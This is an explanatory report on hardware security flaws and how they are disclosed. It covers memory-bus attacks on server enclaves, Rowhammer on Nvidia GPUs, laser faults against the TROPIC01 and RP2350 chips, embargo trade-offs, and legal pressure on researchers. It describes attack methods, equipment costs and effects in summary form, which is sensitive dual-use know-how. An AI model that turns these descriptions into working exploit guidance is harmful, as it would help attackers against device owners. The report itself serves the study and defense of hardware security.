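The attacks work because these servers encrypt the same data at the same address the same way every time. An attacker who watches the memory bus can build up a dictionary of encrypted values and use it to work out a key. Intel's earlier SGX chips for personal computers varied the encryption with every write, but they could protect only 512 MB of memory, and the server versions had to handle about a terabyte.

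Unlike WireTap and TEE.fail, which only observe the bus, Battering RAM interferes with it by making two addresses lead to the same place in memory. Researchers at KU Leuven developed Battering RAM, and the university suggests that a data center's maintenance staff or a government surveillance program could install such a device without leaving a trace (KU Leuven, 2025).

Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report in *TEE.fail* that previous work had put the price of a setup for watching the memory bus at about $170,000. They built a cheap one from second-hand parts, using tweezers and a soldering iron. The attacker must also control the server's operating system, but a server's operator already does.

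TEE.fail forged the Intel attestation that came with an Nvidia GPU's report, then presented a report from a GPU in another computer as its own. It did this without breaking the GPUs. A customer who checked both the attestation and the report would have seen a valid result, even though the work ran without TEE protection. An attestation from a genuine, protected GPU therefore didn't prove that the customer's data was on that GPU.

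Intel learned of TEE.fail in April 2025, Nvidia in June and AMD in August, according to Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves* (2025). Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) confirms that the attack works on 4th and 5th generation Xeon Scalable processors and on Xeon 6, but the company still considers such physical attacks out of scope. Intel had told the researchers that a microcode update couldn't change the encryption engine. AMD also considers these attacks out of scope and announced no mitigations in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Both companies thanked the researchers. SecurityWeek reports that, in response to Battering RAM, Intel pointed to a feature on some Xeon processors that offers partial protection.

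### Is "out of scope" a fair answer?

Intel and AMD had said before the attacks that these products don't fully protect against someone with physical access. A vendor has to limit which attacks it defends against, and stronger protection for a terabyte of memory would be slower and more expensive. Large cloud companies guard their buildings well, and *TEE Anchor* (2026) points out that an attacker who can't reach the machine can't install an interposer.

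However, many customers bought the technology so that they wouldn't have to trust whoever runs the machine, and that person can open the case. Goodin (2025) notes in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* that customers can't know where the hardware is. Some blockchain networks let anyone join with a server that produced a valid attestation, wherever it was. Chuang and colleagues showed that a dishonest operator could profit from this on BuilderNet, which handles Ethereum transactions worth millions of dollars a month, by trading ahead of other users without being noticed.

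The label also affects companies that rely on lists of CVEs, the standard identifiers for known flaws, to find weaknesses in their equipment. They wouldn't find this one, because Intel issued no CVE for it, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 post by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual.

The vendors did not change the chips, so users changed the conditions under which they use them. Chuang and colleagues report that several networks now check whether a processor is in a secure data center, or accept only individual processors on an approved list. The Ritual engineer found that all the networks that published a response either already controlled who could join or added such controls. Intel has specified a way for a data center to sign a statement that it holds a particular processor, but the software had not shipped when the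 engineer wrote. Proof of Cloud, a rival scheme, uses human witnesses to verify where each machine is, which is slow.

A reader of the post asked whether this meant "TEE doesn't work, we should just trust" the big cloud companies. The engineer replied that data centers keep attackers from physically reaching the hardware, but conceded that a government with authority over the data center remains a threat. This is a reasonable defense of the checks, but the protection it describes is much weaker than what attracted many customers.

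### A setting that helped for a year

Rowhammer is a weakness in memory chips that lets a program flip bits in some rows of cells by accessing neighboring rows very rapidly. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) showed for the first time that this works on a separate graphics card, Nvidia's A6000. They found only eight flips in the four sections of memory they tested, but a single flip in the right place cut an AI model's accuracy by 56% to 80%. The attacker needs only permission to run programs on the same GPU, not physical access.

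Nobody can patch the memory cells in Nvidia's A6000 GPU, but its error correction setting (ECC) repairs single flipped bits. The researchers reported the flaw to Nvidia on January 15, 2025. TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Issues Advisory After Demo of First Rowhammer Attack on GPUs* reported that Nvidia recommended turning on ECC in July. Nvidia also asked for an embargo until August 12, after which the researchers would release their code. ECC slows AI tasks by about 3% to 10% and uses about 6% of the memory. *GPUBreach* (2026) showed that an attacker could use Rowhammer to take control of the whole computer. It also found two cloud providers that left ECC off by default.

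In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) then defeated the error-correcting code (ECC) setting. By concentrating memory accesses on the rows that matter, they produced 72,000 to 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte on four Nvidia workstation cards with ECC off, compared with 16 for GPUHammer. At that rate, two or three bits sometimes flip close together, which is more than ECC can repair. On an A6000 with ECC on, they caused about one unrepairable error an hour, each forcing a reset. After four days of preparation, they could also take control of the host computer in under two minutes.

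A dishonest owner could also profit by causing such errors deliberately. After nine of them in one section of memory, which took 18 hours to produce, the card reports itself as defective and qualifies for replacement under Nvidia's returns policy.

The attack didn't work on any of the HBM cards the researchers tested, which use the same kind of memory as Nvidia's main data center chips, or on newer cards with the same type of memory as the A6000. Nvidia learned of the attack on April 29, 2026 and asked for an embargo until August 25. It published a notice four days before that date, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*, and the researchers scheduled the release of their code for November 15. OSG (2026), a US research computing network, told its members that the attack had no CVE.

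### Should there be an embargo when no fix is coming?

Delaying publication can be useful even when a flaw can't be fixed. Suppose a bank has 300,000 flawed cards and can replace 50,000 a month. If the vendor warns the bank privately, a six-month embargo lets it replace them all before criminals can read the paper. A seventh month wouldn't help the bank any further, and would leave other owners unaware of the flaw for longer. The vendor may also need some weeks to find out which products have the flaw.

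These benefits depend on the vendor warning customers before publication. Xilinx had 205 days before Starbleed became public but planned to release its advice on the day of publication. It may have warned large customers privately, but if it didn't, the delay did little for them. Nvidia's customers waited almost six months for advice to switch on a setting they already had. If a vendor decides that an attack is out of scope and plans no mitigation, there is even less reason to delay publication, unless the vendor uses the time to warn customers who rely on the protection.

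The argument for withholding details of an unpatchable flaw for much longer is that attackers can use them for the life of the device. Owners cannot install a patch as they would for an ordinary flaw, so the danger falls only as the devices go out of use.

A rough calculation shows that this argument deserves to be taken seriously. Suppose that the vendor has stopped selling the chip, that owners retire existing chips at a steady rate over 10 years, and that attackers can use the flaw as soon as it is published or someone else finds it. If the finder publishes at once, the average chip is exposed for five years. If the finder stays silent and others find the flaw at a rate of λ a year, the average exposure is five years multiplied by 1 − 2/a + 2(1 − e^(−a))/a², where a = 10λ. This gives about 1.3 years (26% of the exposure under immediate publication) at λ = 0.1, and 4.1 years (82%) at λ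 = 1.

The argument for publication is that owners can't manage a risk they don't know about. If a share m of them immediately replace the chip or stop trusting it with secrets, the average exposure after publication falls to 5 × (1 − m) years. This is less than the average exposure under silence if m is above 74% at λ = 0.1, or above 18% at λ = 1.

The model overstates the benefit of publication because it assumes that owners respond at once, which few do, and that anyone else who finds the flaw is an attacker. But it also leaves out the benefit to people who buy chips while the flaw is still secret, which matters a great deal. Xilinx was still selling the 7-series in large numbers when it learned of Starbleed, and each buyer could have chosen a newer chip if they had known about the flaw.

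The public cases suggest that when someone finds such a flaw, others often find it soon after. At least two groups knew of the Tegra flaw by the spring of 2018. Ender and colleagues thought that someone could have found Starbleed by modeling what Xilinx's documentation described. Independent teams published Battering RAM and WireTap on the same day. This sample is biased, though, because it excludes any flaw that one person found and kept quiet about.

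What owners can do about a flaw varies just as widely. Once the blockchain networks knew that an attestation could be forged for $1,000, they tightened their entry rules to protect money they couldn't otherwise have protected. A family with a Nintendo Switch could do nothing comparable. The case for early publication is therefore much stronger for a chip that companies choose, configure and guard than for one inside a consumer product.

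The finder can also publish the paper first and the code later, as the GPUThor team did by scheduling its code release for almost three months after the embargo ended. Owners learn about the flaw immediately, while attackers who can't rebuild the attack from the paper have to wait for the code. If the flaw is permanent, owners get a few months to prepare before those attackers can exploit it, though the exposure may last for years.

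## Secure chips opened to public testing

Chip makers also often require customers to sign a non-disclosure agreement before building a product around a secure chip, and a customer who then finds a flaw may not be allowed to warn anyone. Two firms have recently been more open. Tropic Square published most of the design of a secure element called TROPIC01, and Raspberry Pi offered a cash prize for breaking its RP2350 microcontroller.

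### Agreements that bind buyers

A product designer needs a chip's full documentation to program it. When someone asked on STMicroelectronics' support forum why one of its secure chips had no datasheet, the moderator, Bensch (2021), replied that full data was available only on request. According to Trezor's *Introducing Tropic Square* (2020), most secure element vendors require an NDA before they release documentation, and some won't sell a chip without one.

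Trezor makes hardware wallets, small devices that keep the keys to their owners' cryptocurrency offline. It says its engineers once considered a certified secure element for a new model and within a few weeks found several critical flaws in it. The flaws let them extract secrets without special equipment. The engineers reported the flaws and began planning to publish them. The vendor's managers then told them that the company would not inform its customers and that the NDA prevented Trezor from telling anyone.

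Outsiders can't check this story, because Trezor names neither the chip nor the vendor. Trezor also had a commercial reason to tell it, since the same post announced that Trezor was founding Tropic Square to develop an alternative. Tropic Square's *Auditable by design* later retold the story with one vulnerability instead of several. Still, the outcome is what one would expect from an NDA that covers everything a customer learns about a chip. Even under the EUCC, other wallet makers with uncertified products would have had no right to a warning.

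Ledger (2024), a rival wallet maker, says its contract with STMicroelectronics forbids it to publish the low-level code that controls the chip's circuits. It says secure element designers require these agreements because they have invested billions in their technology and don't want to let competitors see it.

bunniestudios' *Towards a More Open Secure Element Chip* (2022), a blog post by the hardware designer Andrew Huang, adds two more reasons. The factories that manufacture chips impose NDAs of their own, so a chip designer can't publish everything even if it wants to. The chip maker also has the most to lose from bad news. A cardholder may lose the contents of a bank account, but recalls, replacements and legal damages could cost the chip maker tens of millions of dollars. Huang was advising a start-up that planned a more open chip, so he had an interest in the argument too.

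Vendors don't need such broad agreements to protect their designs. An NDA could cover circuit details and source code but let a customer announce, after a fixed period, that a chip leaks its keys. Vendors that fear recalls have a reason to keep even the leak secret, but that secrecy benefits them to the detriment of buyers.

### TROPIC01

Tropic Square began production of TROPIC01 in 2025, and Trezor uses the chip in its Safe 7 wallet. Anyone can read the chip's datasheet, most of its circuit description and much of its firmware. Tropic Square calls it "auditable, not fully open" because it contains licensed parts such as the random number generator. The laser detectors and the main processor's startup code are also proprietary, according to Ledger Donjon's *Laser Fault Injection on the TROPIC01 Open-Source Secure Element*.

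Tropic Square gave samples of its TROPIC01 chip to the Donjon, Ledger's security laboratory. Ledger competes with Trezor and had suggested in 2024 that a secure open-source chip might be "wishful thinking", so its engineers had little reason to test the chip leniently.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 23, 2025 | The Donjon starts work |
| January 26, 2026 | First successful attack |
| January 27 | The Donjon reports it to Tropic Square |
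| April 21 | Tropic Square sends samples with a proposed mitigation |
| May 6 | The Donjon reports that it can still break them |
| May 7 | The two agree on a publication date |
| June 3 | Tropic Square, Ledger and Trezor publish |
| Late 2026 | Planned delivery of revised chips |
| Spring 2027 | Planned release of the remaining details |

The engineers opened the chip's package and fired a laser at the back of the silicon, which made the chip accept firmware with an invalid signature. They had to repeat the laser attack each time the chip started, after first using it to install their firmware. The two steps together took about an hour on average and could be done without setting off the laser detectors.

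Tropic Square's *Potential Bypass of Firmware Verification by Laser Fault Injection* (2026) acknowledges that an attacker's firmware can read stored user data and private keys. But such firmware didn't immediately give the Donjon access to MAC-and-Destroy, the function that protects a wallet's PIN by using up a memory slot with every guess. The Donjon's engineers spent a month trying to get access and gave up. Tropic Square's staff then found a way in and told the Donjon only that one existed. The Donjon tried again and succeeded.

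Tropic Square and the Donjon are withholding details of how they defeated MAC-and-Destroy, but the episode suggests that this kind of secrecy is fragile. Knowing that an attack existed was enough to prompt an expert team to resume work. The June announcement gave everyone else the same hint, although few attackers could already run their own firmware on the chip.

The embargo on the first attack lasted 127 days, and Tropic Square warned its business partners before the embargo ended. The Donjon then published a full account with power measurements and an explanation of the weak code. All production chips had the flaw. Tropic Square advised customers to disable the chip's update mode, but the Donjon had found that an extra laser fault could force the chip back into that mode nearly 90% of the time, and the whole attack still took less than an hour.

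Tropic Square's *TROPIC01 Security Advisory* (2026), a press release, is more reassuring than the Donjon's results justify. It describes the mitigation as an additional layer of protection and doesn't mention that the Donjon got past it in under an hour. The company does admit in its technical post that the measure only makes the attack harder. Because the Donjon could publish its own account on the same day, customers didn't have to rely on the vendor's wording.

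The press release rates the flaw as medium severity, 5.7 out of 10, and puts the cost of owning the necessary equipment above €30,000. Trezor (2026) told Safe 7 owners that no firmware update could fully fix the chip but that their funds were safe. The wallet backup is not stored on TROPIC01, and an attacker would also have to defeat two other layers, including a second secure element. This sensible design makes Trezor's claim about the funds plausible. A product that relies on TROPIC01 alone lacks these safeguards.

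### The RP2350 challenge

The RP2350 is a general-purpose microcontroller that costs about a dollar. Raspberry Pi doesn't sell it as a secure element, but it can refuse unsigned firmware, detect some voltage disturbances and store keys in write-once memory. Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 Hacking Challenge at DEF CON 2024* (2024) invited people to get past the signature check and read a secret from that memory.

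Raspberry Pi's challenge opened on August 8, 2024, with a $10,000 prize and a deadline one month later. Nobody won, so the company doubled the prize and extended the deadline to December 31. Entry was free and open to almost anyone, but not to the company's staff or people in certain sanctioned places, including Russia and Iran. One of the three judges was independent and had the deciding vote. Entrants kept ownership of their work but allowed Raspberry Pi to use and publish it. The rules didn't require them to keep their findings secret.

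Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency* announced four successful entries in January 2025. The company had promised a single prize but paid each of the four winners $20,000. Hextree, a security firm it had hired separately to test the chip, found a fifth attack.

| Finder | Class | Means | Fixed in the 2025 revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aedan Cullen | Fault injection | Interrupting power to the key memory | Yes |
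| Marius Muench | Fault injection | Brief drop in supply voltage | Yes |
| Kévin Courdesses | Fault injection | Homemade laser system | Yes |
| IOActive | Invasive attack | Focused ion beam machine | No |
| Hextree | Fault injection | Electromagnetic pulses | Yes |

Courdesses built his laser system himself. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) describes it as one of several new systems that cost less than €1,000, less than a tenth of what ENISA assumes for a laser workstation. The RP2350's detectors respond to voltage disturbances, not light, so a homemade laser that works on it might not work against TROPIC01. But vendors who estimate risk from the price of laboratory equipment may overestimate what a patient attacker has to spend. Raspberry Pi said it had lowered its estimate of the cost and difficulty of laser attacks.

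The security firm IOActive attacked the antifuse memory itself, which stores each bit by permanently breaking down a thin insulating layer. Vendors had long advertised this type of memory as almost impossible to read. Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Extraction of Secrets from 40nm CMOS Gate Dielectric Breakdown Antifuses* that imaging a 256-bit key bit by bit would cost more than half a million dollars. Their own method took a day of preparation and a few hours on an ion beam machine, which they estimated would cost about $400 an hour to rent with an operator, or $2,000 for five hours. The method reads pairs of bits together, but it can recover a whole key if the neighboring cells are empty.

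Zonenberg and colleagues at IOActive wanted a target chip they could buy without an NDA, which ruled out many smartcard chips. They also took the prize as a sign that the vendor would cooperate.

According to IOActive's *Novel Invasive Attack on One-Time-Programmable Antifuse Memory* (2025), the attack on the RP2350 is highly likely to work on every product that uses the same family of Synopsys memory made with the same process. Raspberry Pi states in its datasheet which memory it uses, but buyers of a chip without a public datasheet may have no way of knowing whether the finding applies to their chip.

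The challenge exposed existing owners to some risk. IOActive reported its attack in September 2024 and waited until January for the vendor's advisory, but Cullen's attack became public in December, when there was no fix. In August 2025 the finders described all five attacks in a joint paper, *Security through Transparency* (Muench, Cullen and colleagues, 2025). Their *USENIX WOOT’25 Artifact Appendix* (2025) lists the working demonstrations they released, which other engineers can adapt to test their own products.

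The paper also explained why some of the defenses had failed. For example, Muench and colleagues showed in their slides that Raspberry Pi had tuned the voltage detectors to the chip's normal clock speed, but the startup program that Muench attacked ran more slowly. Such details help other chip designers, and a certification report would normally leave them out.

Raspberry Pi began selling a corrected chip at the end of July 2025, about seven months after the challenge closed. In *RP2350 A4, RP2354, and a new Hacking Challenge*, the company lists the flaws the new version fixes and acknowledges that it doesn't fix IOActive's. For that flaw, it recommends a different way of storing keys. It stopped making the old version and withdrew unsold chips from distributors. But it had already sold more than half a million Pico 2 boards, which use the RP2350, and their owners can't replace the chip.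 Buyers can identify the new version by the code printed on it.

### Bounties and permission to test

A private bug bounty is open only to researchers the vendor invites, and they typically have to keep their findings confidential until the vendor agrees to publication. The vendor may learn as much as it would from a public challenge, and an invited team can get design documents that the vendor wouldn't give to strangers. But buyers learn only what the vendor decides to tell them, and they may not even know the program exists.

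A vendor can also authorize research without paying for it. In its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, Tropic Square permits good-faith testing of its published products and promises not to sue researchers who follow the policy. If someone else sues them, the company will confirm that it authorized the work. These commitments don't bind anyone else, so a researcher who takes a TROPIC01 chip out of a wallet, for example, must also follow the wallet maker's policy.

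Tropic Square's disclosure policy starts from a 90-day embargo, which may be longer for hardware, and the company asks researchers not to publish until it has had enough time to release a fix. Read strictly, the policy could have kept the laser attack secret until the revised chips were ready, but the company agreed to publish months earlier. That was better than its policy requires, but a latest publication date would give researchers more certainty.

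### What public testing can show

The Donjon took only 34 days to break TROPIC01, and outsiders found four ways to break the RP2350 in less than five months. Buyers know which versions are affected, and independent engineers can test the repairs. The Donjon's test of the proposed mitigation was especially valuable because without it, customers might have thought changing one setting would protect them.

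A challenge that nobody wins is much harder to learn from. A month into the first RP2350 challenge, an observer could have concluded that the chip was secure. Raspberry Pi's second challenge, which began in July 2025, offered $20,000 for a practical side-channel attack on the code that decrypts the chip's firmware. Nobody had won after almost six months, so the company switched off some of the defenses and extended the deadline, eventually to October 31, 2026 (Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 Hacking Challenge 2*). The code may be very good, or people with the right skills may not have tried. One reader commented that the prize was far too low to attract them.

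A laboratory with well-paid clients has little financial reason to take part. If a specialist's time and equipment cost $1,000 a day, and the specialist estimates a one-in-four chance of winning $20,000, the expected prize is $5,000, which pays for five days. Muench described his entry as a project of several months, with many dead ends. People also enter for the publicity and the fun, and IOActive wanted to demonstrate a service it sells. A criminal group or intelligence agency that already has an attack would probably rather keep it secret.

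The results also don't transfer easily to the most advanced processors. The RP2350 is a small chip made with an old manufacturing process, and a few people can understand most of its security functions. An advanced processor is much more complex, and its maker may be unable to publish the design because of agreements with the factory and with suppliers of licensed parts. Huang's start-up faced this problem even with a modest chip. A company could still run a prize challenge on a closed processor, but entrants would need much more time and money to examine it.

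### Do open designs help attackers?

Publishing a design gives attackers some help. The Donjon's engineers read TROPIC01's published code, noticed that one critical check might fail after a single fault, and timed their laser to fire when the chip performed it. Without the code, they would have had to search more widely.

However, keeping a design secret doesn't reliably stop this kind of attack. Ledger Donjon's *Bypassing Tangem Card Security with a Laser Attack* describes how the laboratory used one laser pulse to reset the password on a wallet card, although the card's chip had a high-level certificate and defenses against faults. The Donjon also got around the laser detectors in TROPIC01, which were among the few parts that Tropic Square had kept secret.

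The chip maker Microchip had a similar experience with a series of secure memory chips whose firmware was confidential. Olivier Hériveaux of the Donjon broke the first with a single laser fault in 2020. He broke its supposedly stronger successor with two, as *Defeating a Secure Element with Multiple Laser Fault Injections* (Hériveaux, 2021) reported. Microchip revised the chip again, and *Triple Exploit Chain with Laser Fault Injection on a Secure Element* (Hériveaux, 2022) presented three more vulnerabilities. This is weaker evidence than the Tangem case, because the first Microchip model had no defenses against lasers. That model was also easy to buy without an NDA, as *Black Box Laser Fault Injection On A Secure Memory* (Hériveaux, 2020) pointed out. Chips that researchers can't easily obtain may look stronger only because fewer people have attacked them.

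Secrecy therefore mostly delays attackers, and the value of that delay depends on the product. Huang accepts that secrecy makes sense for military equipment, where a delay of weeks can matter, the owner controls who gets the hardware, and a device can erase its secrets if someone tampers with it. Bank cards and phones are different because their makers sell them to anyone and the devices may protect the same secret for years. ENISA's guide also gives delay little weight. An attack that takes more than a month to work out earns only three points more than one that takes a few days, against a threshold of 31 points.

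The best time to invite attacks is probably before many people depend on a chip. Suppose a company sells 100,000 chips a month for five years and needs seven months to produce a corrected version. A flaw reported after six months will affect 1.3 million of the 6 million chips, while one reported after three years will affect 4.3 million. Raspberry Pi ran its challenge at launch for this reason. When a reader objected that the company was publicizing ways to break its own product, chief executive Eben Upton agreed and added that the best strategy might change as more vulnerable devices came into use.

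## Pressure on researchers to delay or stay silent

Raspberry Pi paid outside researchers to break its chip and let them explain how they did it. Some vendors that did not invite such research have gone to court over it. Most pressure on researchers is milder than a lawsuit, and the public seldom hears about it.

| Form of pressure | What is at stake for the researcher | What outsiders can learn |
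|---|---|---|
| Lawsuit | A ban on publication, damages, legal costs | The ruling, unless the parties settle first |
| Legal threat | The same, if the vendor follows through | Usually nothing, unless someone publishes the letter |
| Payment with conditions | Money in return for delay, silence or milder wording | Usually nothing, unless the researcher refuses and says so |
| Request for a longer embargo | The vendor's cooperation | The dates, if the paper gives them |
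| Public dismissal of the finding | Reputation | Both sides' statements |
| Dependence on the vendor | Funding, samples, a future job | At most, a line in the acknowledgments |

A vendor can reasonably ask for more time, since many chip fixes take longer than 90 days. The request becomes pressure when the researcher could lose something by refusing, or when the vendor keeps asking without any prospect of a remedy.

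Vendors also have legitimate complaints. Publication can endanger people who have no part in the dispute, and a researcher may have used improperly obtained confidential material. A vendor that gets a day's notice, as AMD did from CTS Labs, has little chance to protect anyone. NXP's 2008 lawsuit against Radboud University relied heavily on the danger to users. Volkswagen's 2013 lawsuit cited the same danger and also claimed that secrets had been stolen.

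### NXP v. Radboud University

MIFARE Classic is a contactless chip that NXP sold for transport tickets and building passes, including the Dutch public transport card. Its security depended on a secret cipher. A group led by Bart Jacobs at Radboud University worked out the cipher by studying how cards and readers communicate. They could then recover a key from a genuine reader in less than a second.

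Radboud University Nijmegen (2008) says it told the Dutch government and NXP about the weaknesses in March 2008, withheld the details from the public, and sent NXP the paper in June. The researchers planned to present it at a conference in Málaga in October. In early July, NXP asked a court in Arnhem to stop them. According to Computable, a Dutch trade magazine, the university had offered to let an arbitrator set the publication date, but NXP did not accept.

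NXP argued that the paper would help criminals break into buildings and travel for free, according to EDRi's *University researcher may publish their findings on NXP Mifare chip*. One of its directors said the company wanted to prevent large-scale cloning and needed time for extra security measures (DutchNews.nl, *Researchers can publish NXP chip exposé*, 2008). The worry was reasonable, since NXP had sold more than a billion of the chips.

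The court refused the injunction on July 18. It treated the paper as speech protected by Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, so it could restrict publication only for strong reasons. *NXP Lawsuit* (2008), a university web page that followed the case, quotes the test as whether there was an "urgent and obvious threat to society". The judge gave great weight to publishing scientific results and to telling the public about a faulty product so that people could act, and found that the university had acted with due care.

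The court blamed NXP's own losses on "the production and sale of a chip that appears to have shortcomings", as quoted in The Next Web's *Free public transport in Hong Kong, Britain and The Netherlands* (2008). That is a good answer to a chip maker worried about its sales. It is less convincing for a company that used the cards to open its doors, because that company had not designed the chip but would still bear the cost of a break-in. However, no embargo that NXP could plausibly have requested would have been long enough to replace a billion cards.

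The researchers were under a temporary gag order until the ruling, according to Computable's *krakers ov chipkaart mogen publiceren* (2008). The lawsuit did not delay their paper or remove anything important from it. They published it in October as planned, about seven months after first warning NXP, with the cipher included.

### Volkswagen v. Garcia

Two of the MIFARE researchers, Roel Verdult and Flavio Garcia, later studied Megamos Crypto, a chip in car keys meant to stop the engine from starting without the right key. With Barış Ege, they found three ways to recover the chip's secret cryptographic key. *Dismantling Megamos Crypto* (Verdult, Garcia and Ege, 2015) describes one that would take less than two days on a specialized computer after eavesdropping on two exchanges between the car and key. Another took 30 minutes, and the researchers used it to start real cars. The third took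 a few minutes on a laptop, but worked only if the car maker had chosen a weak cryptographic key.

The dispute was about how the researchers had learned the cipher, which they extracted from the software of the Tango Programmer, a locksmith's tool that cost about €1,000 and could make new car keys. They told the chip's manufacturer, EM Microelectronic, about their work in November 2012, nine months before they planned to present the paper at the USENIX Security Symposium. Volkswagen heard about it only in May 2013 and went to the High Court in London with Thales, the French company that had developed the cipher.

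The companies argued that the cipher was a trade secret, that the toolmaker must have obtained it improperly, and that the researchers should have realized this. They wanted the cipher kept out of the paper but did not object to publishing two of the weaknesses, which came from weak keys and from the way the chip stored new ones.

Under English law, a court can usually stop a publication before trial only if the claimant is likely to win. Mr Justice Birss thought Volkswagen and Thales were likely to win. He recognized the high value of academic free speech but weighed it against the security of millions of cars. Bitdefender (2015) quotes his concern "that car crime would be facilitated". On June 25, 2013, he granted an interim injunction, meant to last until a full trial.

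The judge also criticized the researchers for refusing to wait longer, although he accepted that they were not to blame for Volkswagen finding out late. He wrote that their talk of responsible disclosure was "not the action of responsible academics". He had described responsible disclosure as telling the manufacturer in advance, which leaves out the publication date that normally comes with the warning. But Volkswagen also had a fair complaint, because it got less than three months' notice of a flaw that would be very hard to remove from cars already on the road.

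Engadget's *UK court sides with Volkswagen on security concerns over key pairing* reports that Garcia could have published without the secret codes but refused, arguing that the public had a right to see the weaknesses. The researchers withdrew the paper. At the 2013 symposium, Verdult gave a talk that left out the paper's technical core, and he and his colleagues posted only a cryptographic fingerprint of the original text. If they release that text, anyone can check that they had written it by 2013.

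The case never went to trial. Garcia, in *Automotive Cyber Security*, describes the outcome as an amicable settlement "without any admission of liability". The researchers presented the paper on August 12, 2015, two years late and 33 months after they had notified the manufacturer. They write that the paper describes the cipher "in full detail", but in one definition they note that they deliberately left out a function, which turns 20 bits of the cipher's internal state into one bit of output.

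The settlement let the researchers publish nearly all of the cipher, which was much better for them than the offer they had refused. The missing function makes the attack harder to copy, but someone with the same locksmith's tool could presumably recover it as the researchers did. Drivers waited two years for the paper, which also explained how owners could protect some keys by locking the chip's memory. The researchers are partly responsible for that delay, since they could have published this advice without the cipher.

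It is hard to know how much crime the injunction prevented. The researchers began the project after police told them about unexplained car thefts and suspected the use of "car diagnostic" devices. If the police were right, some thieves already had a way around the immobilizers. But the researchers noted that none of the tools they knew of could recover a secret key, so their paper could still have given thieves something new.

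### Why the outcomes differed

Article 10 applied in both countries, so the different outcomes came from the facts and how much weight each judge gave them. The most important difference was probably the source of the cipher. The Radboud group had worked it out from NXP's cards and readers, while the Megamos researchers had relied on software from a company that may have stolen it. The London court heard that a laboratory could have extracted the cipher from the chip for about €50,000, and accepted that the researchers could lawfully have published it if they had obtained it that way, although the danger to drivers would have been the same.

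The two cases also differed in how much was already public. Other researchers had described parts of the MIFARE cipher publicly in December 2007, so a ban in Arnhem would have come late, while little was known about the Megamos cipher. The judge in London could also consider a narrower order, because the companies were willing to let the researchers publish everything except the cipher, whereas NXP wanted to block the whole article.

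Neither ruling settles what a court would do next time, because both judges decided before a full hearing of the evidence. A 2016 EU directive on trade secrets, which the UK also adopted, has since clarified that people may generally take apart and test a product they lawfully possess. It would help a researcher who works from the chip itself, but it might not have helped the Megamos team if the court believed they should have known that the toolmaker had misused a secret.

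### Threats that never reached a judge

In February 2007 IOActive planned to give a talk at the Black Hat conference in Washington showing a homemade device that could copy door cards made by HID. HID wrote to IOActive, claiming that the device infringed HID's patents. IOActive, then a small company, withdrew the talk and said it could not afford to fight. HID replied that it had never demanded that IOActive cancel the talk.

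Both accounts could be true, because a letter about patents can lead a speaker to cancel a talk even if the sender didn't ask for that. HID could hardly claim that its patented methods were secret, since patents are public. But patent law can stop people from making or using a device, and a small firm may not want to pay lawyers to find out whether it applies to a demonstration.

In December 2010, the UK Cards Association, which represented card issuers, asked the University of Cambridge to remove Omar Choudary's master's thesis from its website. Choudary had built a handheld device that sits between a bank card and a payment terminal. Among other things, it could demonstrate a flaw that let someone use a stolen card without knowing the PIN. The association complained that the thesis gave criminals a blueprint.

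Ross Anderson, a professor of security engineering at Cambridge, replied that the thesis was lawful and already public, and that his group had described the flaw months earlier. "Censoring writings that offend the powerful is offensive to our deepest values," he wrote. He then had the thesis reissued as a technical report, which made it easier to find and kept it permanently on the university's website.

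The association raised a serious concern about people whose cards might be stolen, and Anderson's reply doesn't remove that risk. But removing one copy of a public thesis would have done little to reduce it. His reply also shows that the effect of a threat depends heavily on who receives it. A senior professor with a supportive university can publish the vendor's letter with a rebuttal, while a student working alone may take the thesis down.

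### How often researchers are threatened

Doe and Whittaker (2026), in *Under Pressure*, surveyed 90 security researchers and 22 journalists. About half of each group (52% of the researchers) had received a legal threat. Of those threatened, only 8% reported a lawsuit, and 63% neither changed nor withdrew their work. However, 44% of all respondents said that fear of threats had affected what they did.

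Doe and Whittaker recruited volunteers through their own websites and social media, so people who had been threatened may have been more likely to respond. Many of the volunteers studied malware, criminals or data leaks. The survey can't show how often chip makers threaten researchers who break the security of their products, and no other survey seems to measure this.

A legal threat can deter a researcher even if the vendor is unlikely to sue. If defending a lawsuit cost $200,000 and 8% of threats led to one, the expected cost of ignoring a threat would be $16,000, while the vendor might have spent a few hundred dollars on the letter. A large company could accept that risk, but a doctoral student without legal support might reasonably give up a paper that a court would have allowed. Some respondents told Doe and Whittaker that they had withdrawn their work because their employers did not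 want a legal fight.

For *Sticking their heads out above the parapets*, Park and Thomas (2026) interviewed 36 researchers in the US and the UK about 130 projects and incidents over more than three decades. They chose people who had dealt with legal risk, so their study explains how threats work but doesn't measure how common they are. Some researchers had dropped projects or canceled talks. Others kept flaws to themselves for fear of being sued or prosecuted, and three reported offers of life-changing sums for their collections and their silence.

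Legal advice often helps. In *The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research* (Pisaniello, Park and Thomas, 2026), a lawyer describes vendors who gave up as soon as the researcher had legal representation. But researchers had mixed experiences with their universities' lawyers, whose job is to protect the university. The Cambridge case may therefore be a poor guide to what most students can expect.

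### Intel's offer to VU Amsterdam

In September 2018 the VUSec group at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam reported a flaw called RIDL to Intel. The flaw let a program read data that other programs had recently passed through the processor's internal buffers. RIDL belonged to a family of flaws that Intel named Microarchitectural Data Sampling (MDS). The embargo on disclosing them ended on May 14, 2019.

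Three days later, TechPowerUp's *Intel Tried to Bribe Dutch University to Suppress Knowledge of MDS Vulnerability* (2019) relayed a story from the Dutch newspaper NRC. The researchers said that Intel had offered them a $40,000 reward and another $80,000 to play down the flaw, and that they had refused.

The word "bribe" in TechPowerUp's headline is probably too strong. Cristiano Giuffrida, one of the researchers, told Wired that Intel had offered $40,000 as an official bounty and $80,000 as a "gift". He thought Intel wanted the bounty to look small so that the flaw would seem less serious. The group threatened to refuse any bounty, and Intel then paid $100,000 openly. If this account is right, the dispute was about how serious the flaw would look to the public, not whether the group could publish it, and the researchers gave up $20,000 so that the public reward would reflect their view of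 the flaw's severity.

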